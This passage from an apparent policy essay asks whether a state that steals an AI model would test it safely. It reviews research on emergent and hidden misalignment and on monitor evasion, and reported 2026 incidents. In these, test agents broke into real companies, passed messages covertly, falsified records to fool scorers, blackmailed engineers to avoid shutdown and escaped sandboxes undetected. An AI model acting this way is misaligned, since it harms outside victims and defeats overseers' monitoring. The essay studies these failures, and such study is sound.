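Betley and colleagues also checked whether experts could have predicted their results. Before publication, they showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Testers now know to look for emergent misalignment, but at the time even a careful thief would have had no particular reason to. There may be other effects that nobody has noticed yet.

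Many kinds of training data besides insecure code can cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance did so. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice and is harder for a thief to notice and remove. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time.

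Even training data without malicious content can have some effect. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of how researchers interpret such experiments, reports rates of about 6% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 5% after training on crude ones.

Training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the original result with GPT-4o but cites a study that found no such misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model. Among the models the paper tested, those that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. If that holds generally, a thief who trains a stolen model further runs a greater risk, since the models most worth stealing have had a lot of alignment training. According to the paper, though, such models may simply be more sensitive to any further training.

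A willing tester can catch the simplest cases. If a retrained model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one. The thief can also compare the model from before and after its own retraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later produce misaligned answers. The thief also has all the data it used for retraining, which it does not have for the original model. Searching that data may not help much, though, because a model retrained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code can later praise the enslavement of humans, even though nothing in the code mentions it.

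*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for misalignment can leave it in place but hidden until a certain context appears. In its experiments, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when prompts resembled programming work than when the same questions were asked on their own. A tester who asked only the plain questions could wrongly conclude that a remedy had worked.

The maker's tests cannot cover such faults, so the thief needs to audit its altered model after every round of retraining. The thief may be reluctant to spend time on this when the change looks small and the model has already passed its tests.

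### How far a good score carries over

When testers find a fault, an operator can train the model not to repeat it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Teaching Claude Why*. Older Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.

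An operator might stop there, even though this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than its successor Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

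The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as the largest earlier set of dilemmas, which had 85 million, and the model also did better on the broader audit. So improvements can carry over to new situations, and a thief can read how Anthropic achieved this. But an operator has to check whether improvements carry over by using tests it has kept out of training, and a manager judged on one test score has little reason to keep other tests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues say that their auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

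An operator can also watch a model and stop it before it does harm. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only with six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning reveals less if the model can do more of its work without writing it down.

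In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An operator could not assume that a monitor that worked well on last year's model would work on a newly stolen one.

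The 45% comes from tests with a weak sandbox and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, though a copy that a thief had retrained to obey every order would presumably refuse less often.

### Scrutiny of the original that also covers the copy

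Defenders of the self-interest argument can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a secret operator can use much outside testing work without revealing itself. Researchers publish their methods, and many publish their tools too. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models and their investigator, so a state can practise on known faults before it audits a stolen model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an automated system for fixing alignment faults, and the company has made that system available for others to use on their own models. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

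The operator can also read what others learn about the original. An unaltered copy has the same weights, so it should behave the same way in the same conditions. If the original is on sale, millions of users and many independent researchers are in effect testing the copy too. When peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated less under observation, anyone with a stolen copy could have read about it the same day. A thief that runs a popular model unchanged therefore benefits from some external scrutiny, even though the people providing it don't know about the copy.

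This benefit is largest for ordinary work, such as translation or programming, because most people use the original for that. Few outsiders test how a model behaves during a months-long intrusion into a foreign ministry. The original's published results may also depend on its maker's instructions, filters and monitors, which the thief has to replace. A thief that took an unreleased model gets no help from users until the company releases it, if it ever does.

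The benefit also shrinks over time. When outsiders report a fault, the maker can correct it in a new version, but the thief still has the old weights and must fix them itself. Retraining makes the copy less like the model that everyone else is testing. Once the maker retires the original, few people will have a reason to examine it.

A model may also have read about a public test during training, which weakens the test for developers as well. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that had finished their main training before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail test. A state can write private tests, and with enough money and good staff, these might be better than the public ones. But it would still have to decide what to test for using only the ideas of the people it had cleared to know about the model.

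Outsiders who examine the original model can warn a secret operator about a fault but, unlike with the model's maker, they cannot check whether the operator acted on the warning.

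## AI testing accidents disclosed in 2026

Researchers had planted the faults in many of these experiments, but in 2026 AI agents also caused real accidents. Agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests. All five employ leading experts and had good reason to avoid such an accident, so their experience is the closest thing to a real-world test of the argument from self-interest.

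The agents were taking tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The operator often turns off some safeguards to find out the most that the model can do. In the accidents, agents also attacked real targets on the internet.

| Operator | When it happened | When the operator noticed | What led to the discovery | Who was harmed | When the public learned |
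|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–13 July, after signs from May onwards | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network, then contact with the victim | Hugging Face, a few other account holders, OpenAI itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic (three accidents) | From April | 24 July | A review that OpenAI's admission prompted | Three organisations, plus other systems that ran malicious software | 30 July |
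| Anthropic (fourth accident) | January | August | Gathering records for METR | Outside organisations | After 31 August |
| Google | May | Late July | Notice from Irregular, a testing firm | Three companies, reportedly with no data taken | Mid-September |
| Meta | May | Late July, according to Irregular | Notice from Irregular | An outside online service | By August |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Its own security monitoring | No known lasting harm, though agents targeted real people | Later in the summer |

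### The warnings at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had seen related behaviour on its own network more than six weeks earlier.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May agents in training began leaving messages for each other on a server meant only for installing software. Some also got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around 26 May.

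On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning of OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. Staff discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, blocked the route the agents had used and replaced it with a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight that night.

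Over the following days, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its network, and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. A day later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI (2026)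 publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The early warnings do not seem to have reached the people who needed them. When the server failed in July, the people leading the response did not understand that agents had built a message board or why this mattered. One team had seen agents using it in May, and the staff on call had seen it eight days before the failure. This looks much like the way warnings get lost in government offices. But OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have been reluctant to interrupt the work or misjudged how serious the activity was.

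OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ on how much the company was at fault. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should" have.

OpenAI might also have prevented the attack with AI monitors, which it was already using to read the reasoning of many of its models but did not run on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has had time to learn what the agents did and what a monitor should look for.

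All of OpenAI's alerts concerned its own network. They flagged a scan, a broken server and a misuse of credentials, but none showed that its agents were inside another company's computers. Agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended. A secret operator could likewise have alarms that protect the operator but nothing that would reveal harm to foreigners.

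The accident hurt OpenAI badly. On 19 July agents read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI stopped all work with the main model involved and paused some training of its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

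OpenAI had a large stake in avoiding the accident, and some of its staff had seen the warning signs. In terms of the accident model, it acted like an operator that bears much of the harm but greatly underestimates the risk.

### Six days of outside investigation

Outsiders wanted more detail than OpenAI's first account gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, as saying the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

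OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days investigating at its offices in late July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

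The usual explanation of the attack, which OpenAI gave in July, is that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly for clues about how to fool the automatic scorer. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding each other, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this.

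The correction matters for prevention because an operator that accepted the first explanation might hide the test solutions better and consider the problem solved, while its agents would still be willing to deceive whoever graded them. Wijk and colleagues found records that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, although the examples were small trials and easy to spot.

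OpenAI drew partly on this investigation for its own report, so it is hard to know whether the company would have reached the same explanation alone. OpenAI also wrote in its August blog post that some agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face because they worried about the scorer.

The investigation had considerable limits, most of which OpenAI set. It covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and addressed seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. It did not examine the signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate. As a result, outsiders did not examine the decision of 27 June, and the only account of it is a few sentences from OpenAI.

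The investigators also could not question the main model involved, though OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' report. According to Wijk and colleagues, it allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

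OpenAI was generous in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge two weaknesses in their work. There were too many long transcripts for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have. They also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

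Some basic facts remained private even after these disclosures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about them.

A state has no commercial secrets to protect from its own internal reviewer, so it could improve on this by giving the reviewer every transcript, the model itself and the power to question the staff who were on call. But it might not want the reviewer to publish a correction, even inside the state.

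### Anthropic finds what was in its own files

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Staff began searching the records of past hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day they had found three accidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

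In the most serious case, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. A third model broke into a company's online application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

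The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and its staff found it in about a day once they looked. This supports the view that a capable operator can discover what its agents have done, but it also shows that an operator with the records, the skills and a strong interest in the answer may not look until prompted.

A secret operator could have read OpenAI's announcement too, and searched its own records that afternoon.

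Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the victims would not have prompted a search. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it might never have faced a complaint. This weakens the idea that fear of being traced will keep a secret operator careful, at least when the intrusions are small.

Anthropic's first search also missed an accident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found this fourth accident in August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, in a set of test runs that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

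Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth accident, because it had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else. An internal reviewer who could demand records might have the same effect, even if the reviewer knew little about AI.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and that could not be solved without leaving the permitted area. It thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

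Anthropic's view of the models' conduct also changed. In July it called the accidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so it thought they had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation.

Anthropic then tested this explanation by restarting Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, from various points in the incident and giving it clearer evidence that its targets were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it backed off only when the evidence was unambiguous.

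Anthropic now describes the problem as misalignment. It concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessly pursued the task despite the possible harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

The model that stopped by itself was one of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism in July. When researchers restarted it from points in its run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

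Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its own published account before METR had reported. It says the first version resulted from its wish to disclose the accidents quickly, but that version was also more convenient. An operator that accepted it would have disconnected the test machines from the internet and put the same model back to work. A secret operator with a deadline would have good reason to accept it, and nobody outside could ask whether it was right.

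METR's own investigation of the four accidents will have a wider scope than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the accidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR.

### One testing firm, four companies

All four of Anthropic's accidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular. The tests left an internet connection open although the models' instructions said there was none. The same problem affected Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their accidents in these tests were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

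Google's Gemini broke into three companies during testing in May, according to *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026). The fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

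Google learned of the intrusions in late July and contacted the companies affected. It did not tell the public until 18 September, when it confirmed a story the Wall Street Journal had reported that month. Google had not disclosed the hacks because it felt they did not require public disclosure, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Google's position has some merit, because the victims knew, the damage was apparently small, and Anthropic had already described the same fault publicly. But for about seven weeks Google was the only judge of how serious its own accident had been. If no reporter had found out, the number of known accidents in 2026 would be lower, and Google would look more careful than it was.

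Meta's model also hacked a real online service. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that this happened during the same series of tests in May. Meta acknowledged the hack in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Constantin argues that the accidents in Irregular's tests are better seen as one supplier's mistake than as four companies losing control of four models. The supplier's mistake does explain the open connection, and that shared cause is a reason not to count the accidents as four independent failures. It explains less about what the models did once connected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept attacking after strong signs that its targets were real, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had forced their way onto the internet.

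These cases are also evidence against assuming that outsiders make testing safer. Irregular's involvement made the companies less safe because the two sides had different expectations of how the tests would run. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have checked the connection or monitored the tests live. A secret operator that built all its own tests would avoid misunderstandings with a supplier, but two departments of the same ministry can misunderstand each other too. Irregular was also a contractor running tests for its customers, which is different from scrutinising them.

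Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own review in July. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July. Google and Meta therefore seem to have learned about accidents from May through Anthropic's review, which Anthropic undertook because OpenAI had admitted to an accident of its own.

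A secret operator would get only part of this help. It could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, but no supplier would tell it that its agents had broken into three companies.

### A government institute catches its own agents

AISI is more like a secret operator than the companies are, because it is a state body that runs other organisations' AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which it gave seven models a hacking task, with 122 runs in total. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

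In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a project maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any harm resulted, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

The activity started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

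This case supports the argument from self-interest better than any other from 2026. A government team used its own equipment to detect the problem and stopped it at once. The agents had not attacked AISI's own systems, so an operator's monitoring can sometimes detect a threat to other people.

The alert came after three days. It came from general security monitoring because AISI had built no monitoring specifically for this exercise. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

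The dates also give reason to doubt that a secret operator would learn from other people's announcements. AISI's agents began attacking real people four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its own agents had done. Although AISI exists to study such risks, it had not yet blocked internet access or started monitoring its tests as they ran.

A secret operator might find it harder to use the kind of alarm that worked for AISI. It would want to watch for data leaving its network, since a leak could expose its theft of the AI model. But an intelligence service that used a stolen model for spying would send traffic through networks like Tor all the time, so its staff would have to pick out the few connections that nobody had ordered.

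### What the known cases leave out

None of these operators was secret. OpenAI could ask Hugging Face about the stolen credentials because OpenAI's existence was already public. A secret operator that found the same credentials would probably have to work out the rest of what happened alone. It could warn the victim anonymously, but the warning might give the victim a clue to its existence.

The victim might still find clues to the operator's identity. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, but its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. Agents focused on a task may do little to hide who operates them, and a large attack leaves many traces. A secret operator therefore has more reason to fear a large, conspicuous accident than a quiet intrusion like those Anthropic's victims missed.

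No one can calculate from these cases how often such accidents happen. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122, or about one in twelve. The models overlap, so most of the difference probably comes from the set-up. AISI had given every agent internet access, while most of the agents in Anthropic's review may never have had it.

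The disclosed accidents are also an uneven sample. Some operators may have had accidents and never looked for them, and others may have decided, like Google, that they didn't need to disclose theirs. These gaps make self-monitoring look better than it is. But a company has little to announce when its staff stop an agent before it reaches anyone's network, so some successes also go uncounted.

The test conditions also limit the comparison. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that its customers' models use. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main accidents. Careful operators can therefore make such accidents much rarer in ordinary work.

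A thief might not want all of those protections. A state that stole a model for hacking would remove its refusals, connect it to the internet and give it hard targets, much as in the tests that went wrong. It would also order its AI agents to break into foreign systems. At OpenAI and AISI, an agent inside another organisation's network was plainly an accident, but the staff of a secret programme would first have to check whether that organisation was one of their targets.

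## How armed forces and security services test their AI

A faulty weapon can kill the soldiers who use it, so armed forces have a stake in testing. They also keep much of their work classified, so they are a closer comparison for a secret operator than AI companies are. The United States has published detailed rules for testing military AI, and China has published far less. But in 2025 and 2026, American leaders shrank the office that checks weapons tests and told their staff to put speed first.

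### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development. The department's policy chief, its head of purchasing and the country's second-highest military officer must then approve it before troops use it in operations.

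At that point they have to verify that tests have measured the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, that operators know how to switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. After that, the military must keep watching for changes that require new tests.

The directive takes some account of harm to foreigners. Reviewers must check that the design allows for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and civilian harm beyond what the law of war permits counts as an unintended engagement. But the directive's glossary sets the goal as "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" rather than the lowest possible risk, and the military decides what is acceptable. Scharre (2023), an expert on autonomous weapons, pointed out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons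 worked as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is weaker, though arguably more accurate about what tests can do.

The directive exempts many weapons from the senior review, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. Both still need ordinary testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons. It would not cover a stolen AI model that broke into foreign networks, and it probably would not cover one that drew up lists of targets for human officers.

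The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish whether any had by then. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or programme managers had designed theirs to avoid it.

### The cut to the test office

The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. It is an internal reviewer, but outsiders could also examine its unclassified annual reports.

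In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational testing office issued a manual on testing AI, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He wrote in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law, and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

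Accounts of the cut differ because they use different staffing figures. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there. The civilian cut was 76% of the authorised posts, or 63% of the official's civilian count. The number of civilian posts later rose to 45.

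The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the order's effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes than before, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped the work of the contractor managing it. More junior staff now do the jobs of the office's deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals, and this may make it harder to challenge a general whose weapon is late.

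The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that the auditors did not confirm any case in which a faulty weapon reached troops because the smaller office had missed the fault. The staff cut was also uneven. The unit that assesses cyber risks had nine of its ten posts back by January 2026, while the office closed a unit that had dealt with emerging technologies.

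Outsiders could then see less of the office's work. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter from lawmakers that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published. The lawmakers also wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cut and had carried out none of the 13 recommendations in an earlier audit of its testing policies. The Pentagon had fully accepted seven of those recommendations, according to GAO.

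Hegseth had a serious argument for the change. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a better weapon may die using a worse one, so a state that cares about its soldiers can rationally test less. But this argument covers only the danger to the state's own side. The testing office already gave foreigners limited protection, because its main job is to find out whether weapons work for American troops, and the cut weakened that protection further.

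### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how far a model does what people intend, but officials also use it for agreement between departments. The sentence comes in a paragraph about the speed of learning and adoption, so he could have meant either. If he meant AI models, he was openly accepting some risk of misalignment to win a race, much as the economic models of racing predict.

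Elsewhere, the memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to eliminate, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board might be able to waive Directive 3000.09, because it is department policy rather than law, although the memorandum does not mention the directive. Hegseth also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, but the unclassified text requires no comparable report on accidents.

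A defender could reply that early use is a kind of testing. Hegseth wants troops to try AI tools and report problems within days, and an authorised customer can ask the maker about a model that the maker has already tested. This should work well for faults that users notice, such as a planning tool that sends supplies to the wrong base, but it would be a poor way to learn about harm to people who cannot complain to the users.

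Under the memorandum, contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of a model, and the department must use models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military applications. A supplier that can refuse some uses provides a little outside scrutiny, but an operator that stole its model is not bound by a supplier's limits.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) tells security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that it is reliable and controllable. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to propose standard methods of testing AI. It also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. The introduction to *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that this places accountability in the chain of command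 rather than with outside regulators. Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, and the memorandum in effect relies on his being right.

The pressure for speed continues. Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and Vincent reported in December that officials already had short deadlines for it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

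### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

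Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike on an Iranian school comes from leaks. In September, Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relays the main findings: outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had hit the office responsible for protecting civilians, so if the leaks are accurate, the Pentagon had weakened the internal reviewer with the most reason to look for harm to foreigners.

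The Pentagon has not published the findings of the inquiry it began in March into the Iran school strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

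People dispute how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, a system that helps officers find and choose targets, had recommended the school site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Old intelligence could have misled a human analyst just as easily.

David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but we would still not know how carefully that person checked. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is more than one every minute and a half. Many officers may have shared the work, but the main danger of such a system may still be that it produces targets faster than people can check whether the information behind them is current.

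Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer will know even less about how a stolen model is used than about how an open, paying customer uses it.

The military had tested Maven and knew some of its weaknesses. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven did much worse in snow. Such a test helps an army avoid wasting missiles, but it would not reveal that the information about a building was out of date.

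The attacking state's own investigators reportedly found that the Minab strike was a case of the state taking too little care when the victims are foreigners. It was not a case of misalignment, since no public evidence suggests that the software pursued an aim of its own. The investigators' reported candour counts in favour of internal review, but the strike was known worldwide, and a UN mission and reporters were asking the same questions. If a stolen AI model shut down a foreign hospital's network, the attack might leave nothing like missile fragments to identify the attacker, and there might be no inquiry.

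### When armed forces reject their own weapons

There is good evidence that armed forces will give up or restrict automated weapons that fail. The Sergeant York used radar and a computer to track aircraft and aim its guns. The government had spent about $1.8 billion on it and cancelling it was embarrassing, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did so in 1985 because realistic tests had shown little improvement over existing weapons.

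In 2025 two unmanned boats collided during a US Navy test off California, and Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a company that supplied software for such boats. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental AI that had learned to recognise targets. When testers gave it images from a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. The testers, who wanted a working weapon, had found a fault that the AI's scores did not show.

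Troops can also refuse to use a tool that has passed enough tests to be deployed. In 2007 the US Army sent three small armed robots to Iraq, but commanders never had them fire in combat. An army official later said that a robot's gun had moved when nobody intended it to, a danger that was obvious without an outside inspector.

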